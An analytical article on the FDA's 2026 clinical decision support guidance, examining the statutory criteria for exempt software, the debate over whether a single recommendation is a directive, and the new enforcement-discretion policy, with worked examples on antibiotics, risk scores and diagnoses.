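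A prediction like this presumably depends on how the readings change from day to day, so the definition, read literally, would make them a pattern. The frequency of the readings again seems to be the best explanation. In another example, a program that monitors for heart attacks using signals from wearables, including heart rate and breathing rate, fails Criterion 1. Both programs can use heart rate from a wearable, but the heart attack program analyzes signals, while the first program uses daily figures.

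Data from wearables can therefore count as medical information, but it matters which software produces the daily figure. A decision support program can take in an average that the wearable has already calculated. If the program calculates the average itself from the raw sensor data, it is processing a signal and is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

This gives developers an incentive to use less detailed data. Hourly readings may show sooner than daily ones that a patient is getting worse, but a program that uses them is a device. In this respect the input rules still reward the "dumber software" that Makary complained about. The FDA is only partly responsible, since Congress put the word "pattern" in the Act. But Congress didn't define it, so the agency could have chosen a narrower meaning.

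### What counts as medical information

For a tool to be exempt, an input that isn't an image, signal or pattern must still be medical information. Under the 2022 guidance, a fact about a patient qualified if it was the kind that clinicians normally share, and generally can share, when they talk to each other or to a patient who is making a decision. Gonzalez and Newberger recall that this "raised eyebrows", because nobody knew what clinicians normally communicate.

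The FDA now uses a broader definition, which covers information used in or related to a patient's care. How commonly clinicians discuss the information no longer determines whether it qualifies. Information they rarely discuss can qualify if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to patient care and people can understand it properly in context.

A new footnote describes the sources the FDA has in mind. They generally reflect knowledge and practices that the medical or scientific community widely recognizes and accepts, and that scientific evidence supports. The FDA mentions peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and consensus documents. It also mentions textbooks and reference material from accredited medical institutions, government agencies and professional organizations.

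Suppose the treatment guideline for a rare disease relies on an enzyme level that most doctors never mention. Under the 2022 wording, a software company would have had to argue that clinicians normally discuss that level. Under the 2026 wording, the company can cite the guideline instead.

The FDA had already used the idea of acceptance in 2022 to explain the conversation test, saying that the information's relevance to "the clinical decision being made" had to be well understood and accepted. In 2026 acceptance became the main test, and the information now only has to be relevant to "patient care", which sounds easier to show.

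Companies should be wary of relying on that difference. When the FDA describes its policy on single recommendations, it excludes a risk calculator that uses genomic data without "established relevance to the diagnostic recommendation". That wording is much closer to the 2022 standard. A company would be safer if it could show that accepted sources support using the data for its program's specific purpose.

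The requirement for accepted sources can also exclude a program that uses no images or signals. At the March town hall, FDA staff discussed software that drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings. They said it would fail Criterion 2 if it based the diagnosis on information that could not be verified as coming from accepted sources.

### New kinds of data

Covington objects that the FDA has not addressed tools that use novel data sources, proprietary algorithms or emerging evidence. For example, two good peer-reviewed studies might link a new blood marker to kidney disease before most kidney specialists have heard of it. Under the footnote, data should be widely accepted as well as supported by evidence, but the FDA doesn't say how much of either is enough. Doctors can take years to accept good research, and during that time a developer can't be sure whether its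 product is exempt.

There is also a legal objection, because the Act requires "medical information about a patient" but doesn't require it to be well understood or accepted. In ordinary English, the result of a new blood test is medical information even if no textbook discusses it. Critics of the 2022 guidance accused the FDA of adding conditions to the statute, and they could make the same objection here.

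A published study doesn't help a tool qualify for the exemption if the tool's input is a signal. Someone at the town hall asked about a program that analyzes a short voice recording and makes mental health recommendations, using a method validated in a peer-reviewed clinical study. FDA staff answered that it would probably fail Criterion 1, because it analyzes a signal or pattern, and probably Criterion 2 as well. They compared it to the guidance's example of software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough.

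Criteria 1 and 2 concern a program's inputs, so proprietary algorithms are less of a problem under them than Covington's list implies. A secret formula that uses only age and potassium level can meet both, though its secrecy matters under Criterion 4.

There is also a good argument for the rule on accepted sources. The FDA doesn't check exempt software before doctors use it on patients, so it helps if other people have already examined what the input means. With a new marker, the company selling the software may be the only one that has studied it closely. A doctor surprised by a recommendation based on potassium can ask whether the level makes sense for that patient, but has little to compare an unfamiliar marker with. The company can still sell such a program through the device process, where the FDA can look at its evidence, but a small developer may not have the time and money to do this.

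This argument works well for unproven data but poorly for some of the patterns. Clinicians understand hourly oxygen readings and repeated troponin tests well, and plenty of published research supports using them. A program that relies on them fails to qualify for the exemption because of how frequent the measurements are. The FDA could stop excluding repeated troponin tests by reading "pattern" more narrowly, but only Congress could exempt software that analyzes scans.

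## What counts as a recommendation rather than a directive

Criterion 3 requires a program's output to support or provide "recommendations" to a clinician. Congress didn't define that word, and the FDA and its critics have disagreed about it since 2022, mainly over whether giving a clinician only one answer counts as a recommendation or a directive.

### The FDA's three conditions

The FDA reads Criterion 3 as covering software that:

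1. gives a clinician information and options, specific to a condition, disease or patient, to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision
2. does not give "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive"
3. is not meant to replace or direct the clinician's judgment

The 2022 guidance had the same three conditions in the same words. It also had a fourth, about time-critical decisions, which the FDA has since removed from this list.

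Three kinds of output can meet the criterion: a list of options, a list in order of priority, and a list of next steps, for example after a hospital stay. The FDA doesn't say how long a list must be or how much its items must differ. In one of its examples of exempt software, a program works out which class of over-the-counter drug is most likely to relieve a patient's seasonal allergies, then lists the drugs in that class. This output counts as a list even though the program has given a single answer to the main question of what kind of drug to use.

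The FDA deleted much of its 2022 explanation of these conditions, including a list of outputs that would fail: a specific course of prevention, diagnosis or treatment, a specific follow-up directive, an urgent alarm, and a treatment plan for a particular patient. It also deleted passages saying that risk scores and statements that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease would fail, and a warning that clinicians were more likely to accept "a single, specific, selected output" without considering other information.

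Covington points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the Act, though the deletions suggest that it has. Gonzalez and Newberger couldn't see why the agency had turned to enforcement discretion instead of broadening its reading of the criterion.

The FDA also removed two of the 34 device examples in the 2022 guidance, the only two that counted as devices solely because their output was too specific. One program searched for patients who might be addicted to opioids, using their medical information, family history, prescription patterns and location. The other named a chemotherapy drug for a patient with cancer. The rule against specific outputs is still in the guidance, but each of the 32 remaining examples has some other problem, such as analyzing an image, supporting an urgent decision or not explaining the basis for its output.

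### Is one answer a directive?

The FDA's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- The Act exempts software whose purpose is to support or provide recommendations.
- Software that gives a specific output directs the clinician instead of recommending something.
- Therefore, software that gives a specific output is not exempt.

The critics accept the premise about what the Act exempts, which comes directly from the statute. They could also accept that some outputs are not recommendations. In one of the FDA's examples, a program uses scans to create a patient's radiation treatment plan. A clinician reviews the plan, but it is closer to instructions for delivering the treatment than to advice about which treatment to choose.

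People often recommend a single option, which weakens the claim that every specific output is a directive. A cardiologist might write to a family doctor, "I recommend starting a statin," and the family doctor can still decide against it. Whether advice is a directive depends on how free the recipient is to reject it. The number of options is a poor guide to that, since "Give one of these two drugs now" offers a choice but is still an order.

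The FDA uses "recommendation" in its ordinary sense. It introduces its examples of single-answer tools as software functions that "provide only one recommendation that is clinically appropriate". One "recommends a specific FDA-approved antibiotic agent" for a clinician to consider, and another produces "a specific diagnostic recommendation". Yet the FDA says that specific outputs fail Criterion 3 because the software isn't meant to support or provide recommendations. A company challenging the FDA's reading would probably quote these examples. The agency could reply that it wasn't using the word in its legal sense there, but courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning.

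Some of the software the FDA lists as exempt also tells the clinician to do one particular thing. One program advises clinicians to cancel redundant test orders. Another warns that a patient with asthma should not get a certain type of beta-blocker. The FDA might treat these differently because they are safety notices, but the first program still recommends a specific action without offering an alternative.

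### Does the plural matter?

Covington suggests that in 2022 the FDA relied heavily on the Act's use of "recommendations" rather than "a recommendation". The FDA didn't make this argument in either version of the guidance, but it would help explain why the agency wants a list.

The Dictionary Act, a federal law on how to read other federal laws, makes this argument difficult. Under the Act, "words importing the plural include the singular" unless the context indicates otherwise, so a law about software that provides recommendations would normally cover software that provides only one. The plural also fits a program that gives one answer per patient, since it can make thousands of recommendations across thousands of patients.

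The FDA could reply that the context does indicate otherwise. Under Criterion 4, the maker must not intend the clinician to rely primarily on "any of such recommendations" when making a decision about "an individual patient". That wording best fits software that gives several recommendations for each patient.

Courts sometimes give weight to a plural. In *Life Technologies v. Promega* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a single component was not enough under a patent law about supplying a substantial portion of an invention's "components" from the United States for assembly abroad. However, a neighboring provision of that law dealt separately with supplying a single component, so the plural distinguished the two provisions. The decision support exemption has no separate provision for a single recommendation.

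The phrase "any of such recommendations" also creates a problem for the FDA, because it makes each item on a list a recommendation in its own right. If "drug A" is a recommendation when it appears above drugs B and C, it is hard to see why it stops being one when the program removes B and C.

### What Criterion 4 already does

King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, an October 2022 law firm note, argued that the FDA had added conditions to Criterion 3 that are not in the Act. The firm read the guidance to mean that software had to recommend more than one option to meet the criterion, although the Act does not distinguish between one option and several. It traced the problem to the 2019 draft, in which the FDA separated software that "informs" a decision from software that "drives" it. The firm thought the agency had kept this distinction in 2022 and only replaced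 "drive" with "direct".

King & Spalding also urged the industry to consider suing and mentioned its own success in similar cases, so it had a commercial interest in the argument. But the firm was right that the conditions it objected to are not in the statute.

A stronger objection is that Criterion 4 addresses the FDA's 2022 concern that a clinician would accept a single answer without thinking. In that criterion, Congress required exempt software to let the clinician review the basis of its recommendations. According to Al-Faruque, the CDS Coalition's petition made a similar point.

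Suppose a program names one antibiotic, cites the guideline it used and shows which facts about the patient mattered. A doctor can check this reasoning and choose another drug. A program that doesn't show its reasoning fails Criterion 4 and is a device regardless of Criterion 3. The FDA's reading of Criterion 3 therefore matters most for programs whose reasoning doctors can easily check, and Congress had the least reason to worry about those.

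The Act's procedure for bringing exempt software back under regulation also suggests that software can be exempt without leaving the clinician's judgment fully intact. The Secretary must consider, among other things, how far a function is meant to support that judgment. There would be less reason to consider this if exempt software always had to leave it fully intact.

### The best case for the FDA

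The FDA's best argument is that Criterion 3 must have some effect of its own. Congress could have exempted software that provides "information" or "results" to clinicians, but it chose "recommendations," which implies that the clinician still has a decision to make. If every output about diagnosis or treatment were a recommendation, that choice of word would hardly matter.

Criterion 3 also concerns what the software is for, and its design can be evidence of that. A maker whose software shows one diagnosis and no alternatives may well expect doctors to accept the diagnosis, even if the label says the doctor decides.

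A list can also protect patients in a way an explanation doesn't, because a doctor may check the reasons for one diagnosis without comparing it with others. Suppose a program suggests pneumonia and gives five good reasons. The doctor may find them convincing and never think of a blood clot in the lung, which can cause similar symptoms. A list of three likely diagnoses might have included the clot.

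This is a good reason to show alternatives, but the FDA could ask for them under Criterion 4, since knowing what a program rejected is part of understanding why it chose its answer. The argument doesn't prove that a single answer can't be a recommendation, and it is weak when only one answer is reasonable. The critics' reading of the text is better, even though the FDA has identified a real risk.

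### Two exempt tools that come close to one answer

One exempt program uses a patient's family history and BRCA1 status to recommend that the clinician consider more frequent mammograms or an additional breast ultrasound. The FDA classifies this output as a list of options, as it did in 2022.

The list has only two options, both of which amount to more screening, and leaves out keeping the patient on the usual schedule. King & Spalding noticed that the program implicitly identifies the patient as high risk. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that displayed the risk explicitly, as a score or probability, would have been a device.

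By contrast, the FDA says the heart program that flags a possible irregularity from five heartbeat intervals fails Criterion 3 as well as Criterion 1, because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive. Both programs find something worrying and suggest more tests. The most obvious difference in their outputs is that only the heart program names the suspected problem. The FDA has deleted its statement that saying a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease is a specific output, but this example still seems to rely on it.

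That distinction is hard to reconcile with Criterion 4, which requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for the software's advice. The mammography program has to explain why this patient might need more screening, and the explanation is that the patient's risk is high. A developer who took the 2022 text literally would have had to give the reasons for the advice without stating that the patient's risk was high.

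The other exempt program is new in the 2026 guidance. It uses information such as a cancer patient's diagnosis and confirmed biopsy results to show a clinician that the patient is in the population for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. The program must follow the drug's current labeling and meet Criterion 4.

In 2022 the FDA reached the opposite conclusion about a very similar program, in one of the two device examples it later deleted. That program also used the patient's diagnosis and confirmed biopsy results, and it identified "a specific FDA-approved chemotherapeutic agent". The FDA called this a specific treatment output and said the program failed Criterion 3.

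| Output about chemotherapy | Guidance | FDA's view |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved drugs for the patient's cancer | 2022 and 2026 | Can be exempt |
| One specific drug | 2022 only | Device |
| Patient fits one drug's labeled population | 2026 only | Can be exempt |

The older of the two single-drug programs selects a drug, while the newer one reports that the patient is eligible for a drug. The patient may be eligible for several other drugs, and eligibility alone doesn't make a drug the best choice. The newer example also has a precedent in the 2022 guidance, which exempted recommendations about using a prescription drug in line with its labeling.

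In practice the difference may be small. A developer could change "Recommended: drug X" to "This patient meets the labeled criteria for drug X" and keep the rest of the program the same. An oncologist who sees only one drug on the screen might respond similarly to either message.

The FDA is probably lenient here more because the software must follow the drug's labeling than because of how its output is worded. The agency has already reviewed the evidence behind an approved drug's label, so it has less reason to worry about software that applies the label correctly. That is a sensible way to judge risk, but it concerns the quality of the software's source and doesn't help to distinguish a recommendation from a directive.

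### What Loper Bright changes

Under Chevron deference, named after a 1984 case, federal courts often accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, even if they would have read the law differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still consider the agency's view.

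If the dispute over "recommendations" reached a court, the FDA would have to persuade the judge that its reading was the best one, not just a reasonable one. The plural form of the word, its ordinary meaning and the role of Criterion 4 would therefore matter more than they would if the judge were inclined to defer to the agency.

The effect is limited because courts rarely gave Chevron deference to informal guidance like this. They gave it weight according to how persuasive it was, and they still can. But before 2024, the FDA could have put its reading into a formal regulation and expected more deference. It can still issue a regulation, but a court would now decide independently whether the regulation fits the Act.

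Courts find an agency's view more persuasive when the agency explains it carefully and applies it consistently. The FDA is vulnerable on both counts. King & Spalding found an example in the 2019 draft, which described a program that identified hospital patients with type 1 diabetes who were at higher risk of heart problems after surgery. The FDA said then that the program would be exempt if clinicians could evaluate its reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's 2022 position on risk scores. The 2019 draft wasn't entirely consistent either, since the firm found another passage in it that suggested the opposite.

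The 2026 guidance keeps the rule against specific outputs but drops the 2022 argument that a single answer discourages clinicians from looking further. A judge might still give weight to the FDA's view of how clinicians use software, because that is a factual question within its expertise, but the FDA would need to present evidence.

The FDA kept its position after the *Loper Bright* decision. Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance* describes questions and answers dated December 20, 2024, about six months after the decision, in which the FDA repeated that exempt software provides information or options instead of a specific output or a single recommendation.

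### Evans's argument about doctors' speech

Barbara Evans, the law professor who filed the second petition against the 2022 guidance, thinks both the Act and the Constitution limit the FDA. The CDS Coalition had made a different constitutional argument, accusing the FDA of intruding on the states' power to regulate medical practice, according to Fox in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*. Evans considers that approach unpromising because courts have been unreceptive to it, as she explains in the introduction to her article, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* post. She relies instead on the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

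*FDA Regulation of Physicians' Professional Speech* (Evans, 2024) gives "recommendations" and "medical information" their ordinary, broad meanings because Congress left both terms undefined in the statute. Evans argues that the FDA narrowed them to regain authority that Congress had taken away. In her view, if the agency thinks that specific or urgent recommendations are dangerous, it should use the statute's procedure for bringing exempt software back under regulation, which requires evidence and public comment.

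Evans also criticizes the evidence that the FDA did offer. The 2022 guidance cited one source on automation bias, a six-page paper from a 2004 aerospace conference. The 2026 guidance cites only that same paper on the subject.

She begins her constitutional argument by noting that doctors give most of their care by speaking, as when they explain a diagnosis or advise a patient. She cites a 2011 Supreme Court decision that creating and sharing information is speech, and a 2018 decision in which the Court was skeptical of giving professional speech less protection. On her reading, the government must show that the harm it wants to prevent is real before it restricts the information doctors use to form their advice. She adds that doctors already analyze the same information in their heads, and that the FDA has no power to stop them.

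Evans petitioned as a patient who wants advice from doctors who can use these tools. FDAnews' *Petitioner Says FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance Violates First Amendment* quotes her claim that the guidance, though voluntary and aimed at developers, has a "practical binding effect" on doctors. Doctors can't use a tool that developers withdraw or never build.

The procedural argument, like Senator Cassidy's version of it, holds only if Evans is right about what the four criteria mean.

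The speech argument faces a bigger obstacle because the FDA regulates a product a company sells, and doctors can still tell their patients whatever they think is right. MRI scanners and blood tests also supply information for medical advice, and the FDA has long reviewed them. If affecting the information available to doctors were enough to violate the First Amendment, much of that regulation would be in doubt. Evans argues that those devices are different, but a court would need a clear way to distinguish them from software, which can also give a wrong result.

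Evans's argument is stronger for Criterion 3 than for most device rules. Suppose two programs use the same data and algorithm and both show how they reached their results, but one displays the best drug and the other displays the best three. Under the FDA's reading, the first is a device and the second can be exempt, solely because of what each displays to the doctor. That looks more like regulating the content of a message than checking whether a scanner works.

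When a law has two plausible meanings and one raises serious constitutional doubts, judges often choose the other. Evans's argument could therefore help a software company win on the meaning of "recommendations" even if the court never decided whether the FDA had violated the First Amendment.

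## Tools that give a single recommendation

A program that names one diagnosis or one drug fails Criterion 3, because the FDA treats a specific answer as a directive. Under the 2022 guidance, the maker had to add other options or expect the FDA to regulate the program as a device. The January 2026 guidance gives some of these programs another route to market. In *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, Covington lawyers Danzis and Dworkin (2026) call this the most consequential change in the new guidance.

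### The policy and its conditions

The FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion for tools that give a single recommendation when "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the tool meets every other criterion for the exemption.

A program that gives the only sensible answer must still meet the other criteria for the policy to cover it. A program that identifies an obvious fracture on an X-ray may be giving the only sensible answer, but the policy doesn't cover it because it analyzes an image. The policy also doesn't cover a program that names the only suitable drug without showing the basis for the recommendation, because it fails Criterion 4.

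A tool that qualifies still fails Criterion 3 and is therefore a device. In its slides for the March town hall, the FDA labels each of its examples as meeting all criteria "except for Criterion 3". In January, Arnold & Porter wrongly listed three of the examples as functions that could satisfy Criterion 3. A company that followed their reading would wrongly think the law exempted its product.

The FDA seems to waive only the part of Criterion 3 that rules out specific outputs. The criterion also requires that the user be a clinician and that the software not be meant to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. In all seven of the FDA's examples, a clinician considers or reviews the output. A program that selected a prescription and sent it straight to the pharmacy would presumably not qualify, even if the prescription was correct.

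### The seven examples

The FDA describes seven tools that the policy covers. For each one, it also describes at least one changed version that it would still regulate. The reasons in the table come from the town hall slides.

| Tool the FDA leaves alone | Version it still regulates | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Cardiovascular risk:** predicts future events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a substance the heart releases under strain | Also uses genetic variant data with no established relevance | Fails Criteria 1 and 2 |
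| Cardiovascular risk | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Fails Criterion 4 (urgent) |
| **Cognitive impairment:** creates a treatment plan from the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and patient preferences | Also analyzes PET scans | Fails Criterion 1 (image) |
| **Antibiotic choice:** recommends one FDA-approved drug from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Fails Criterion 1 (signal) |
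| **Radiology summary:** summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests one diagnosis based on guidelines | Also analyzes the image | Fails Criterion 1 (image) |
| Radiology summary | Bases the diagnosis on information that can't be traced to accepted sources | Fails Criterion 2 |
| **Differential diagnosis:** uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest several diagnoses, or one if the others are highly improbable | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images, waveforms or other signals | Fails Criterion 1 and directs the clinician's judgment |
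| **Chronic low back pain:** assigns the patient to one type of care, such as conservative treatment or a visit to a spine surgeon | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency | Fails Criterion 4 (urgent) |
| **Lung transplantation:** estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after surgery | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Fails Criterion 4 (urgent) |
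| Lung transplantation | Uses images, genomic data or other data not well understood and accepted for that purpose | Fails Criteria 1 and 2 |

The radiology example matters to companies that make documentation software. Covington notes that the FDA has previously treated some software that helps with clinical documentation as administrative support, which doesn't have to meet the four criteria. A program that only tidied up the radiologist's wording might therefore not need this policy. The program in the example is clearly decision support because it suggests a diagnosis.

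### What takes a tool outside the policy

The changed versions have three kinds of problem: forbidden inputs, urgency, and data or sources whose relevance isn't accepted. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) groups them similarly.

Four of the ten versions fail because they analyze images or signals. Any program that does so fails, regardless of how many answers it gives.

Three of the tools are too urgent. The heart tool is the clearest example because its inputs stay the same and only the prediction period changes. But how long the clinician has to decide matters more than the prediction period. The lung transplant tool's 90-day estimate includes patients who die within days of surgery, yet doctors use it while planning the transplant, when they have time to check it. At the town hall, FDA staff said that a tool predicting harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail Criterion 4.

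The remaining three use data or sources without accepted relevance. In the heart example, the FDA objects to variant data "that does not have established relevance", which could mislead a developer into thinking that relevant variant data would be fine. But the FDA says in its slides that this version also fails Criterion 1, which doesn't depend on relevance. A file of genetic variants counts as a pattern even if every cardiologist agrees that the variants matter. A finished genetic result in the patient's record, like the BRCA1 status in the mammography example, is a safer input.

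The lung transplant example could mislead developers in a similar way. The only problem given in the slides for the version with near real-time measurements is its urgency, but a less urgent tool that used the same measurements would probably still fail Criterion 1.

FDA staff also objected that the version of the diagnosis tool that establishes a definitive diagnosis directs the clinician's judgment "instead of recommending a differential diagnosis", which is a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. It isn't clear what they would say about a program that used only symptoms and laboratory values but still called its diagnosis definitive. Describing pneumonia as the only likely diagnosis is safer than stating that the patient has it.

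### The reversal on risk scores

In 2022 the FDA said that software giving a risk score or probability for a specific disease failed Criterion 3. Read literally, that statement covered even simple calculators whose points a doctor could add up by hand.

The FDA deleted that statement in 2026, and two of its seven examples, the heart and lung transplant tools, now give risk estimates. But the agency has not said that risk scores meet Criterion 3. Someone asked at the town hall whether a tool with a single risk score was exempt or was a device under enforcement discretion. FDA staff answered that enforcement discretion applied, provided that the tool meets the other criteria and that "providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate".

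The staff also answered a question about risk scores for hospital patients, including those in intensive care. They said the type of patient doesn't by itself determine a tool's status. A score for intensive care patients could therefore qualify if it meets the other criteria and doctors don't need it for an urgent decision.

Some risk predictions remain regulated. The program that predicts hospital stays for heart failure patients is still on the FDA's list of devices. Like the cardiovascular risk tool, it uses routine measurements to predict heart trouble. The FDA says the difference is that the hospitalization program supports a time-critical decision, but it doesn't say how far ahead the program predicts. Gonzalez and Newberger similarly complain that, for the cardiovascular tool, the FDA rules out a 24-hour prediction without saying what period would be long enough.

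The status of the opioid program that the FDA removed from its device examples is also uncertain. It would still fail Criterion 3 because it identifies patients with a possible addiction. For the program to qualify for the new policy, its maker would need to show that a possible addiction was the only appropriate output and that accepted sources supported using a patient's location to identify it. A mistake could be serious, because a doctor might refuse pain relief to a wrongly flagged patient.

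Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from programs that nobody has properly validated. Under the policy, a company doesn't have to show the FDA its validation before selling a tool. Criterion 4 calls for a description of the validation, but the clinician has to judge whether the testing was good enough.

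Doctors have a harder time spotting errors in a risk score than in a drug recommendation. They may recognize an unsuitable antibiotic, but an inaccurate probability can look reasonable. Suppose a calculator gives 1,000 patients an 8% risk of a heart attack and 160 of them have one, twice the predicted number. Each doctor may see only a few of these patients and never notice the error. This is a good reason to check risk scores across many patients, which the new policy leaves to the companies and hospitals that use them.

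### One antibiotic tool, several versions

Small changes to an antibiotic tool can change its legal status. A program that helps family doctors treat bladder infections might use the patient's symptoms, allergies, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to choose one FDA-approved drug. It would cite a treatment guideline and show why it ruled out other drugs. We assume for now that these facts about the patient leave only one suitable drug.

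This version is a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements against it. Each row below describes one change to the original version.

| Change | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Input:** adds a laboratory report that names the bacterium | Device, no enforcement | The report is medical information |
| **Input:** adds raw spectroscopy data from the patient's sample | Regulated device | Fails Criterion 1 |
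| **Time frame:** helps treat patients who may have sepsis and need a drug at once | Regulated device | Fails Criterion 4 |
| **Evidence:** relies on a new blood marker that only the company has studied | Regulated device | Fails Criterion 2 |
| **Evidence:** no longer shows the guideline or the reasons for its choice | Regulated device | Fails Criterion 4 |
| **Options:** several drugs are suitable, and the program lists them | Not a device | Meets all four criteria |
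| **Options:** several drugs are suitable, but the program shows only one | Disputed | Depends on the meaning of "only one option" |

Laboratories can identify bacteria with spectroscopy, which measures how a sample interacts with light. The program can't analyze the spectroscopy data itself, but it can use the result from a legally marketed test. It may recommend the same antibiotic to the doctor in both cases.

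The sepsis version might recommend the same drug for the same reasons, but the policy doesn't cover it because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check those reasons.

The version that lists several drugs is legally safer than the original because the law exempts it, while the original depends on the FDA choosing not to enforce its requirements. If only one drug is suitable, the company could get the exemption only by adding drugs that its program had ruled out, or perhaps by changing what the program claims to do. The FDA's new chemotherapy example suggests one such change, reporting that the patient fits the population on the drug's label. But the agency has not said whether it would accept this for antibiotics.

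### When is only one option appropriate?

The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate" or explain how a developer should decide that only one option fits that description. Danzis and Dworkin say this makes the boundaries of the policy unclear. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), a law firm article in the National Law Review, points out that the FDA also doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

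The guidance doesn't say who makes the decision. In practice, the developer has to decide first, because it can sell the tool without asking the FDA. The agency might disagree later, perhaps after a patient has been hurt.

Penicillin is the only recommended treatment for syphilis during pregnancy, so a program that named penicillin would clearly meet the condition. Bladder infections are more typical, because guidelines list several acceptable drugs for many patients. A patient's allergies and earlier treatment may rule out some of these drugs, but often more than one remains.

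Several of the FDA's own examples don't obviously involve only one appropriate option:

- The treatment plan for cognitive impairment takes account of the patient's preferences, which usually matter because there is more than one reasonable choice.
- Two competent doctors could disagree about whether a patient with chronic back pain should see a surgeon yet.
- The antibiotic tool uses only symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and these will often leave several suitable drugs.
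- A risk estimate isn't an option at all. The options are what the doctor might do about the risk, such as prescribing a statin or waiting.

One explanation is that the FDA was assuming the tools in its examples each had only one clinically appropriate output. At the town hall, FDA staff said the heart, cognitive impairment and antibiotic tools qualified "assuming" this was true. On this view, the antibiotic example shows that a tool qualifies when only one antibiotic is appropriate, not that this is normally the case. Patient preferences could fit too, since a patient who refuses one of two treatments leaves the doctor with the other.

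This makes the examples consistent with the policy, but much less useful. Developers mainly need to know when the condition holds, and they can't learn that from an example that assumes the answer. The explanation also doesn't work for every example, because the staff stated without any such assumption that the back pain tool had one appropriate output.

The differential diagnosis example comes closest to giving a standard. The tool may present one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But the FDA doesn't give a percentage or say whether the danger of a missed diagnosis matters.

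Suppose a program estimates a 98% chance of pneumonia and a 2% chance of a blood clot in the lung. Of 1,000 such patients, about 20 would have the clot, which can be fatal, so many doctors would want to know about it. A sensible standard would account for how serious the alternatives are as well as how likely.

### Three ways to read the condition

The strict reading is that a tool qualifies only if no other appropriate option exists. The consulting firm Hardian Health takes this view in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, warning that many people wrongly think the FDA now permits any single output. It says a tool that gives only one recommendation is still a medical device if other appropriate ones exist. Every tool under the policy is still a medical device, but Hardian Health seems to mean that the FDA would still regulate this one.

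A looser reading is that the tool may give one recommendation if that recommendation is appropriate. The FDA's introduction to its examples describes functions that "provide only one recommendation that is clinically appropriate", which could be read this way. The staff's comment about risk scores also fits, because the staff asked whether giving a single score was appropriate, not whether any other score would be.

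An intermediate view is that a tool may give the best option even if others would also be appropriate. Danzis and Dworkin describe the objection to the 2022 guidance in these terms, as a problem for tools whose guidelines pointed to "a single optimal path".

The difference matters in ordinary cases, such as a bladder infection for which the guideline prefers drug A but also accepts drugs B and C. Under the strict reading, a program that names only drug A doesn't qualify. It does qualify if the test is whether the drug is the best one. Under the loosest reading, a program could name only one of the three, even B or C, and still qualify.

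The strict reading fits the policy best. The FDA's condition is that "only one option" be appropriate, and the word "only" would be nearly redundant if a tool could give any one of several appropriate options. At the town hall, FDA staff also described the policy as covering functions for which "only one clinically appropriate recommendation exists", which is hard to reconcile with a looser reading.

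Risk scores need a different test from treatment recommendations, because a score isn't one of several treatment options. The most natural test is whether a single score suitably answers the clinician's question. It usually does when the question is a patient's one-year risk of death after a transplant. Different formulas can give different risks for the same patient, but doctors don't normally choose among them as they would among drugs. The FDA could clarify the policy by stating separate conditions for scores and recommendations.

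A company whose product closely matches one of the FDA's examples has less to worry about under any of these readings, because the agency would find it awkward to act against an antibiotic tool just like the one it said it would leave alone. The strict reading matters more to companies whose products differ from the examples, and those companies have the least guidance.

### Patients differ, but the software is one function

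The FDA classifies software functions, and a developer has to work out a function's status before knowing which patients it will be used for. An antibiotic program that always names one drug would meet the strict condition for a patient who has only one suitable drug, but not for a patient who has three.

The tool in the differential diagnosis example shows several diagnoses when several are reasonable and only one when the others are highly improbable. An antibiotic program could likewise list all the suitable drugs and show a single drug only when the patient's circumstances rule out the rest. This design would satisfy even the strict reading, as long as the program rules out drugs correctly.

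The FDA says the diagnosis tool fails Criterion 3, even though it sometimes produces a list that would meet the criterion. Apparently, the whole function counts as a device if it can ever give a single answer. A competing tool that always shows at least two diagnoses can be exempt, however unlikely the second one is.

### The case for the policy

The main benefit of the policy is that developers no longer have to add unnecessary options to their recommendations. Under the 2022 guidance, the maker of a program for treating syphilis in pregnancy would have had to accept device regulation or list an alternative to penicillin, and any alternative would have been worse for the patient.

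According to Danzis and Dworkin, critics complained that the old rule made developers "engineer artificial choice" into their tools. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, was among those who feared companies would deliberately limit what their AI products could do to avoid the cost of device regulation, according to the National Law Review article.

Padding a list with options that the program has already ruled out can also hurt patients. A doctor in a hurry might assume that every option listed is reasonable and choose the wrong one. Even a careful doctor has to spend time rejecting the unsuitable ones.

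Under the strict reading, little is lost by showing a single recommendation. A list helps mainly by reminding the doctor of good alternatives, and there are none when only one option is appropriate. But the program may wrongly conclude that there are no others. For example, it might miss an allergy recorded elsewhere in the patient's record, which a second drug on the screen could have helped the doctor notice. Criterion 4 reduces this risk because the doctor can see which facts the program used and why it rejected the alternatives.

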